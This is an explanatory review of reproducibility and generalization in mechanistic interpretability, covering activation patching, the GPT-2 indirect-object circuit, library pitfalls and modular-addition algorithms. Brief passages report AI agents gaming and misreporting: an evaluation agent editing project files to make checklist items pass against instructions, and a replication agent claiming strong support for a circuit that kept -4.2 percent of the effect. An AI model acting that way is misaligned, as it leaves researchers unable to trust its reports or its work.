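# Reproducibility and limits of interpretability research on single small models

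## What a single-model interpretability study measures

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which may number in the millions or billions, until its predictions are good, but nobody writes down the procedure the parameters end up carrying out. Researchers try to recover that procedure afterwards, much as a programmer might reverse-engineer software without the source code. A typical study explains how one network, often a small one, does one task.

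Explanations of a single model would be far more useful if they carried over to other networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of the field's studies used only toy or small models. If different models form similar mechanisms, those studies also teach us something about large models. Otherwise, researchers have to analyze each model separately for each task.

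### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work on language concerns transformers, the family of networks to which GPT-2 and its successors belong. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions: at a given token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones and brings in a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is therefore

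$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $a_i^l$ comes from the attention heads and $f_i^l$ from the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes from a prompt, such as the output of one head. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the prompt. GPT-2 small, the model in the example below, has 144 heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

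### Probes, ablation and patching

The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label for each input from the activations that input produces. If the classifier does well, the activations contain information about the label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that this is only a correlation, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. It suggests using probes to generate hypotheses and then testing them by intervening on the network.

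Ablation is such an intervention, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and see what breaks. Choosing a replacement value is difficult. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may rely on the component's usual average. Using that average is often better, though Rai and colleagues describe a case where it fails too. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre, where no real input would put it. The network may then misbehave because the value is strange, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the component mattered.

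Activation patching avoids much of this by using a value from another real input. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of interpretability techniques for non-experts, illustrates the method with two prompts and three runs. The first run records the activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". The second runs the model normally on "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

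The results of activation patching can depend on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes copying an activation from a clean prompt into a corrupted one, which tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behavior, from copying the other way, which tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behavior. Suppose component C works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone then does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while corrupting either one breaks the behavior. If A or B alone is enough for C, restoring either one brings the behavior back, while corrupting only one does nothing. Two teams could therefore patch the same model on the same prompts in different directions and get different lists of important components, even if neither made a mistake.

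Patching also finds only what differs between the prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will locate the components that handle the two people and miss those that determine that the answer should be a country. Heimersheim and Nanda say that the method does not show how the model behaves outside the chosen set of prompts.

Researchers use these tools to look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that the researcher claims carries out a particular behavior. Its faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior when everything else is ablated.

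### One circuit worked through

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which sets out to explain how GPT-2 small completes a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper generates its sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words.

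Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Under softmax, raising $e$ to this difference gives the ratio of the two names' probabilities. The average difference over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49 percent. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference for patching because it cancels out the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally. It therefore can't show how the model predicts that a name should come next.

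For the corrupted prompts, Wang and colleagues used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is the obvious answer. They then used a refinement called path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value from the three-name sentence, holds the other heads at their original outputs, and lets the change reach only a chosen destination. A large fall in the logit difference indicates that the path is important.

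The researchers worked backwards from the output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a strong positive effect on the logits. These "name movers" attend from the end of the sentence to the names and copy what they attend to, mostly "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Those four depend on earlier heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. The algorithm is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that remains.

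Wang and colleagues ran an especially convincing test of the middle step. They overwrote the outputs of the four steering heads with values from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now had the higher logit by nearly as much as "Mary" had before. This shows that the heads' outputs affect which name the model favors, which a correlation between activations and names could not have shown.

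The full circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Two of them reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Another eight are backups that take over copying when the name movers are knocked out. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent. Which heads count as part of the circuit is partly a matter of judgment. Wang and colleagues included backup heads whose effect passed a 2 percent threshold, a choice they call arbitrary. The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, while the full paper gives 26.

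Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches the full model on its own. When they replaced every other head's output with its average over three-name sentences, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it kept 87 percent of the effect. They also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit and the model still agree after both lose the same heads. The two agreed when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the whole original effect. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the full model on faithfulness but was easier to prove incomplete. An explanation can evidently score high on faithfulness while leaving out working parts.

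The study also did not explain what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these together destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose role nobody had yet described.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design sentences that should confuse the model. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent normally. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing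 the circuit. The steering heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

Faithfulness has no single formula. Wang and colleagues took a difference between the model and the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use a ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

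Here $m$ is a score such as the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with everything ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the network on that score. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use it for two separate aims: finding components that help performance, and finding all components that affect it. These aims can conflict. For example, dropping the two heads that oppose the right answer may well improve the circuit's score on the task while making it a worse description of GPT-2 small.

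### Why researchers choose small models and synthetic tasks

The IOI task has stayed popular for reasons largely unrelated to indirect objects. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same task in the same model, lists some of them: its single-token answer is easy to score, its templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work is available for comparison.

Synthetic tasks are generated by a known rule. In modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock), researchers know the right answer to every problem and some candidate intermediate steps, so they have something definite to look for. The network may still reach the answer by an unexpected route. Researchers can know the mechanism itself if they build it into the model. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known indirect object identification (IOI) circuit so they could score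 interpretability methods on recovering the right connections.

Some arithmetic tasks are small enough to test on every input. The arithmetic set in *MIB* covers all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers, for addition and subtraction, in about 75,000 items. The indirect object identification (IOI) templates produce far more inputs. A hundred names give 9,900 ordered pairs, and combining these with places, objects and templates gives tens of millions of sentences, which are still only a tiny part of English. Researchers therefore have to test a sample, which can miss the cases where their explanation of the model fails.

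A small network also takes little compute to train, so researchers can train it many times, which is the only direct way to learn whether a mechanism was an accident of one training run. Sharkey and colleagues compare the ideal research model to the fruit fly in biology. It should be open, need little compute, represent many systems, be trainable again from open data, and come in several versions that differ only in random seed. The models researchers use most, including GPT-2 and a transformer trained on modular addition, meet only some of these conditions.

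Wang and colleagues similarly defend their narrow study, arguing that close work on one task in one model reveals phenomena likely to occur elsewhere. The backup heads are a fair example. They show that a network can compensate for damage, which is a warning to anyone who uses ablation, whether or not later work confirms the particular 26 heads.

Some researchers doubt that studying a real model on narrow prompts is the right approach. Real language models seem to pack many functions into the same components, a phenomenon called superposition. A head that looks like only a name mover on IOI sentences may mostly do something else on ordinary text, so an explanation drawn from the narrow prompts could mislead about the model as a whole. IOI sentences are also rare in ordinary text, so training put little pressure on the model to do this exact task well. On this view, one might as well study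 a toy model trained on the templates, since the explanation would at least cover everything the toy model was trained to do.

Wang and colleagues found that induction heads, which other researchers knew for continuing repeated sequences, serve in the IOI circuit as a signal of where "John" had occurred. Toy models are clearer because they avoid superposition, which is much of what makes real models difficult, but researchers cannot use them to explain why a particular deployed model behaves oddly on a particular kind of input. Sharkey and colleagues worry that studying either small toy models or selected subtasks of larger ones may reward methods that fail in settings that matter for safety.

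### Reproduction, replication and generalization

The terms for checking a result are not settled. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range of closely related terms" and notes that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match other sciences. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the current ACM definitions say that a different team reproduces a result when it uses the same experimental setup and replicates the result when it uses a different setup.

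Other papers define these terms differently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a program at the NeurIPS conference, calls a result reproducible if it holds with the same data and tools, replicable if it holds with new data, robust if it holds under a new analysis of the same data, and generalizable if it holds when both the data and the analysis change. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) uses reproducibility as an umbrella term for three kinds of replicability, which apply under technically, statistically or conceptually identical conditions.

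None of these definitions quite fits interpretability, because the network under study is itself the product of a partly random training process. Two studies can use the same code and data but different networks. A workable division separates reproduction, replication and generalization. Reproduction means rerunning the original code, data and weights to check whether they give the reported numbers. Replication means asking the same question again with a new implementation, new training runs or a new sample of data. Generalization means that the claim holds for models, tasks or inputs that the original study did not examine.

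*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) notes that a paper is hard to reproduce when it shares only a written description, but that a successful reproduction is then strong evidence that the result generalizes, because the second team had to rebuild everything else. If a paper shares the full experiment, a second team should get the same numbers, but the match is weaker evidence of generality.

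Much interpretability research, as Sharkey and colleagues note, aims at understanding state-of-the-art models well enough to give assurances about their safety. Between the IOI circuit and an assurance of that kind lie several separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Someone else can run the published code on the published weights and get the same logit difference and the same 87 percent.
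2. If someone trains GPT-2 small again from a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights, the new network does the task with the same kinds of heads.
3. A second analysis of the original network, with another form of ablation or a fresh sample of sentences, picks out the same circuit.
4. The circuit also explains sentences outside the 15 templates, and perhaps related tasks.
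5. Other models use the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and again found a few heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.
6. Knowing the mechanism justifies calling a system that contains it safe for a particular use.

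## Whether published code gives the published numbers

To check the 87 percent figure published for the IOI circuit, a researcher would start with the original code and the public weights of GPT-2 small. The result depends on software choices that papers often leave out, even though the model is already trained and its output for a given prompt is nearly deterministic. A wrong choice may crash the program, or it may produce a plausible number that differs from the published one.

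### What has to match

A model's name doesn't always settle which weights to use. Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters from different points in training, and TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, lets users pick one by its step or token number. A mechanism that forms late in training will be missing from an early checkpoint. Papers can also be unclear about the model itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2 medium as the model for one of its six tasks, but its appendix gives GPT-2 XL for the same task. Readers have to work out for themselves that the highest head number in that circuit, 15, fits GPT-2 medium, which has 16 heads per layer.

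The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also causes mistakes. GPT-2's tokenizer treats " Mary" with a leading space as a different token from "Mary", so code that looks up the wrong one reads the wrong logit. Libraries also differ on whether to put a special start token before the prompt. Adding one shifts every later token by one position, so an intervention at the old position of "John" changes the token before it. Heads often give the start token much of their attention, so Haklay and colleagues exclude it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. A head that gives 0.5 to the start token and 0.4 to "Mary" would then score 0.8 for "Mary", while another team that doesn't rescale might report 0.4.

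The IOI sentences use randomly chosen names, so a second team needs either the original sentences or the random seed to reproduce the published average. A new sample would give a different average. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so an average over 20 sentences is about 70 times noisier than one over 100,000.

Researchers also have to read activations at the same point in the network. "The residual stream at layer 9" could mean the vector before that layer, after its attention heads or after its MLP. These vectors all have the same length, so code that reads the wrong one runs without an error. *nnterp* (2025) points out that each architecture in Hugging Face Transformers, the standard collection of model code, has its own naming conventions and internal structure. TransformerLens rewrites every model in one common form, while another library, NNsight,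 wraps the original code. The rewritten models are easier to compare, but each may differ from the original implementation.

TransformerLens can also change the weights on purpose. Before the attention heads or the MLP read the residual stream, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its scale, giving $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies by learned weights $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$. Next comes a matrix $W$ with its own bias $B$. *further comments*, a page of notes on TransformerLens, explains how the library folds the LayerNorm parameters into that matrix:

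$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + B = \hat{x}\,(\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W) + (bW + B)$$

Both sides give the same output, so folding doesn't change the model's predictions. It does change the value just after LayerNorm, which is $\hat{x}$ with folding and $\hat{x} \odot w + b$ without. Two researchers who ablate the same model by setting that value to zero will therefore get different results if only one of them uses folding, because the next step outputs $bW + B$ with folding and $B$ without.

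Another option centers the weights that write to the residual stream by subtracting their mean. LayerNorm would have removed the mean anyway, so the predictions again stay the same, but a probe trained on the original residual stream may do badly on the centered one. The last matrix, which produces the logits, can also be centered. According to the TransformerLens documentation, this changes the logits but not the log probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output of softmax. It therefore changes the logit of "Mary" but not the IOI logit difference.

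The defaults for these options vary by version. The older TransformerLens loader folds LayerNorm and centers the weights unless the user turns this off. The loader recommended since version 3.0 keeps the raw Hugging Face weights, so its activations match Hugging Face rather than older TransformerLens results. A compatibility mode restores the old numbers. Haklay and colleagues explicitly turned off folding and both kinds of centering in their code, so readers can see the choice. Unusual models need more care. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* includes code for loading a GPT-2 without LayerNorm into TransformerLens and a warning that one library function behaves incorrectly unless the user also changes a setting by hand.

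Numerical precision matters most when a result is close to a threshold. TransformerLens can run models in 32-bit numbers or in 16-bit formats such as bfloat16. For values between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding alone can move a logit near 20 by about 0.06. Averaging over many sentences cancels most of this error, but a head close to the 2 percent cut-off for the IOI circuit could still cross it. Mixing formats can also make a program fail, as happened in TransformerLens before a fix, when the code converted attention values to 32 bits for stability while the rest of the model stayed at 16. Thread count and device type also affect rounding, but mainly when someone retrains the network.

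Even with identical activations, two teams can compute different values for the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit keeps. If the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5 and the circuit's are 1 and 3, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 67 percent, while averaging the ratios for each sentence gives 80 percent. A paper could report either figure.

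Package versions affect nearly everything above. Code that installs the latest version of a library, instead of a particular one, picks up new defaults and bug fixes without anyone editing it.

### Rerunning thirty projects

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, looked for such problems in actual projects. They built MechEvalAgent, an automated evaluator that reads a project's write-up, runs the code and fills in a checklist. It is based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs).

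They tried it on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects in three groups of ten:

- Replications by an AI agent, which received a known result to test, such as the IOI circuit or modular addition.
- Open-ended studies by an AI agent, on questions such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write an exact number of words.
- Repositories that human researchers had written for their papers, including one on locating and editing facts in GPT models.

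The checklist has 23 yes-or-no items. The coherence items cover whether the conclusions match the results, whether the work followed its plan and whether it reports error bars or statistical tests. The reproducibility items cover whether the code runs, whether it computes what it should and whether someone else can restore the software environment. To assess reproducibility, one agent also repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the original report, and another checks whether the new numbers are within 5 percent of the old ones. The remaining items, on generalizability, cover whether the finding holds for at least one new model or input, or whether a new method works on at least one similar task.

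MechEvalAgent evaluated every project three times. Over 90 percent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 percent had at least one coherence failure. Human experts used the same checklist, averaging 2.2 hours per project, and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported another 51 that the humans had not. Its verdicts agreed with the humans' more than 80 percent of the time. Versions of it that could read the report but not the code, or read the code but not run it, agreed with the humans only about 45 percent of the time and failed too many projects.

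One failure was in an agent's replication of a study on how GPT-2 predicts acronyms. The agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three evaluations. The agent's figure came from only the first 20 examples, which its report didn't mention, so MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The circuit did better on the full data, so the agent hadn't inflated its result, but the method it described would not reproduce the number it reported. The human judge had found nothing wrong.

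Missing code is harder to work around. One human-written repository accompanies a 2024 paper on erasing concepts from language models. The paper reports a probe analysis and tests of the method's robustness to attacks, but when Bai and colleagues accessed the repository in January 2026, it contained neither the probe-training code nor the attack code, so nobody could rerun those parts from it. Another repository, for a 2025 paper on how models track characters' beliefs, had a notebook that would not open because it lacked a closing curly bracket. The missing attack code and the missing bracket each count as one failure on the checklist, although adding the bracket would take only a minute if nothing else is wrong with the file.

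The 90 percent figure needs careful reading because a project counts towards it after failing a single reproducibility item, and it fails an item if it does so in just one of the three evaluations. There are eleven items, one of which applies only to projects with a demo. A project with an independent 78.9 percent chance of passing each of the other ten would still have about a 91 percent chance of failing at least one.

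That 78.9 percent is the human-written repositories' average pass rate over the whole checklist. The agents' replications averaged 75.0 percent and their open-ended studies 75.7 percent. The human work was much better at reporting uncertainty. Six of the ten repositories passed the item on error bars and statistical tests, while none of the agents' twenty projects did. Still, over 90 percent of the 30 projects, which means at least 28, failed something under reproducibility. Only twenty of the projects were the agents', so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories must have failed something too.

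Some of those failures may have little bearing on whether the code reproduces the published numbers. One item penalizes code that repeats an earlier block without adding anything, which is untidy but doesn't affect the result. Humans and MechEvalAgent agreed on that item only 30 to 40 percent of the time. When Bai and colleagues required two failed evaluations out of three, instead of one, to fail an item, more items passed and overall agreement with the humans rose to 89.4 percent.

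The human comparison is also weaker than it first appears, because the three experts were co-authors of the paper and only one of them judged each project. The same experts also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgments at over 4.7 out of 5. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements come from different readings of the checklist, so the 51 extra failures are probably not all human oversights. The count of 51 is also uncertain, because the appendix gives the average number of issues per project that only MechEvalAgent found, and these averages imply a total of about 137 over 30 projects.

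In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to make an item pass, although it had been instructed not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and used version control to catch any changes.

The study is good evidence that running the code reveals faults that reading misses, and that published repositories often have at least one. It can't be used to estimate what share of published interpretability results are wrong, because ten human-written repositories are too few and a failed item may be anything from a missing experiment to a duplicated block of code.

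### When the agent may have seen the answer

The agent replicating the IOI study wrongly concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Its circuit kept −4.2 percent of the logit difference, compared with 87 percent in the original paper. On average, the agent's circuit slightly preferred the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect the agent may have been repeating published work it had memorized during training.

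Haklay and colleagues tested for this kind of memorization. They built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, gave it the components of circuits from earlier papers and had it run experiments to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then judged how well its explanations matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well across six tasks, though rarely perfectly. The researchers then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments or search the web. It listed the name movers and the steering heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5 could also recall parts of the circuit.

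This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task while analyzing the heads, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms. It also didn't reproduce the published findings perfectly, although a model that had memorized them might be expected to.

An agent can also get close to the published explanation by guessing. On a task that requires tracking which object is in which box, Claude said it did not know the published circuit, but it often described an algorithm much like the one in the paper. There may be only a few sensible ways to solve such a task, and the prompt suggests them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments also matched the published explanations about as well as the agent did. A good final score therefore doesn't show that the agent's experiments led it to the answer.

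To see whether the results mattered at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

If Claude were only recalling the paper, more noise should have made little difference. Accuracy on the IOI task fell substantially once $\alpha$ went above 0.7, so Claude was using the data. The small drop in accuracy below 0.7 is harder to interpret. At $\alpha = 0.7$, an attention weight of 0.8 on "Mary" still contributes 0.24 in the right place, which may be enough for Claude to detect the pattern. Claude could also have relied on its memory of the paper.

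The published answer may also be wrong. One paper had labeled an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. Scoring agents by their agreement with the literature would have lowered the agent's score for this disagreement.

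So when an agent confirms a published finding, the useful evidence comes from the experiments it ran. MechEvalAgent could not have recalled from the acronym paper that the correlation was 0.72 on the full dataset. An agent's verdict that a circuit matches the literature is much weaker evidence, because the agent could have reached it without an experiment. A better test would use a network for which the remembered answer is likely to be wrong, such as a GPT-2 small trained from another seed, where the circuit may use heads with different indices.

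In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI research system of the same name, which has a library of 32 interpretability methods. They compared it with Claude Code and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research, on 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only the claim to be tested, not the paper or its code. The researchers call this reproduction, but it is replication by the definitions used here, since the systems had to design and run new experiments.

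Three human experts scored the experiments on their use of data, design, execution and analysis. Mechanist averaged between 83.3 and 92.2 percent on these four measures, roughly 9 to 13 percent higher than Claude Code and 31 to 38 percent higher than AI Scientist. Two language models also judged the systems and ranked them in the same order.

These percentages measure how well the systems carried out the experiments, not the share of the 16 claims that held up. The scoring rules allow a result that differs from the original paper's if the system explains the difference plausibly. That is a sensible way to judge an experiment, but it means Mechanist's 92.2 percent for execution and MechEvalAgent's 90 percent failure rate measure different things and don't contradict each other.

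Ordinary software problems caused much of the difficulty here too. AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing packages, unusual dataset layouts and model checkpoint paths, and ended with only a minimal working experiment. Claude Code handled these problems better but sometimes changed the method. In one case it replaced the required technique with another way of steering a model, which makes any agreement with the original harder to interpret.

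Wang, Fang and colleagues describe no test for memorization in this comparison. Using recent papers lowers the risk, and blocking access to them stops an agent from looking up the method, but neither removes what a model learned in training. The agent can also see from the claim what result to expect.

Their own paper also describes one case study inconsistently. In it, a "student" model picks up unsafe habits by training on the answers of an unsafe "teacher", even though a filter has removed the unsafe ones. The main text names Qwen3.5-9B as the starting model for both, but the appendix names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the teacher. In the standard version of this experiment, teacher and student start from the same model, so anyone repeating it would first have to ask which description is correct.

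## Whether the mechanism recurs when the model is trained again

Rerunning published code on published weights can't show whether a second training run would produce the same mechanism. Some researchers have compared attention heads across Pythia language models trained from different seeds. But researchers have studied retraining most closely on modular addition, because they can train and analyze hundreds of networks on that task.

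### The algorithm in one network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, then gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

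They then worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into sines and cosines, which place the number on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi k a/113$. The attention heads and the MLP combine the values for $a$ and $b$ through the identity

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and its counterpart for the sine, which together give the position of the summed angle. The last step compares that angle with the angle of each candidate answer $c$. For a modulus $p$, the score is

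$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on frequency $k$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, and every term does so when $c$ equals $a+b$ up to a multiple of $p$.

One case small enough to work by hand has $p=7$, $a=3$, $b=5$ and the single frequency $k=1$. The sum $a+b$ is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

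| Candidate $c$ | $8-c$ | $\cos(2\pi(8-c)/7)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 5 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.90 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.90 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.22 |

The right answer, 1, wins because seven sevenths is exactly one turn.

With a modulus of 113, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one at a single frequency. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ puts it 112/113 of a full turn away. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

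Nanda and colleagues give strong evidence for this account in the network they analyzed. A weighted sum over the five frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in the logits. Removing those frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also report broadly consistent results for networks with other depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data.

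### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the clock, because people add angles to work out that three hours after ten is one. The clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on $a$ by values that depend on $b$, and attention makes that possible. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a version of the model, this time with modulus 59, in which every attention weight was the same constant. It still reached 100 percent accuracy, but it used another method, which they named the pizza.

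A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average falls inside the circle, and its direction is enough to identify the sum. Its length depends on how far apart the inputs are, which adds a factor to the score at each frequency:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the factor of 0.62 lowers the winning score from 1.00 to 0.62 and the runners-up to 0.39. For 1 and 4, the factor is 0.22, which leaves the right answer only 0.08 ahead. The method fails completely when the inputs lie exactly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Pizza networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. When Zhong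 and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers), its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent.

Two measurements distinguish pizza networks from clock networks, and a program can take both on any trained network. The first compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ with how it responds to small changes in the embedding of $b$. The responses were 99 percent similar in a typical pizza network and 33 percent similar in a typical clock. The second measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs. The pizza scored 0.17 and the clock 0.85.

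Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks whose attention mixed the constant and ordinary kinds. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock algorithm. A setting that a paper might mention only in its appendix can therefore determine which algorithm a researcher finds.

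That boundary covers a minority of the networks, because only 34 percent of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed the test for circular embeddings, and fewer than 12 percent of those with two, three or four layers did. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or Lissajous curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Plotting sine waves of different frequencies against each other produces Lissajous curves, so some of the rejected networks may also be built from sine waves, in a less orderly arrangement.

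### Two readings of the same permutation networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the modular addition algorithm was a special case of a more general one. They studied groups, which are roughly sets of operations that can be combined and undone. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another. A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to each operation $g$ so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations.

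In the algorithm they propose, the network turns $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them and scores each candidate $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is largest when $c$ is the result of combining $a$ and $b$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, which is the earlier formula again.

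A group has several basic representations, just as modular addition has several frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the five-card shuffles, changing only the seed. The networks most often used two representations, one of which records only whether a shuffle is even or odd. Some used others, some used more than two, and none used the six-dimensional one. The researchers distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share a principle but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. They took their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and warned that interpreting one network is not enough to understand others.

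In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) disputed the shared principle as well. They rebuilt the same setup, trained 128 networks on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six, and found that most neurons received only a few distinct input values. Those values corresponded to cosets, which here are sets of shuffles with something in common, such as where they send a particular object.

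Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether two shuffles in a row bring the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle sends that card to some intermediate position, and the second brings the card from one particular position to position 1. The card arrives only if those two positions are the same. The neuron adds two numbers, one for each shuffle. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where the first shuffle sends the card. The second comes from the same list with the signs reversed, depending on which position the second shuffle brings to position 1. The two numbers sum to zero only when the positions match. There are 25 such questions about five cards, and together their answers identify the combined shuffle.

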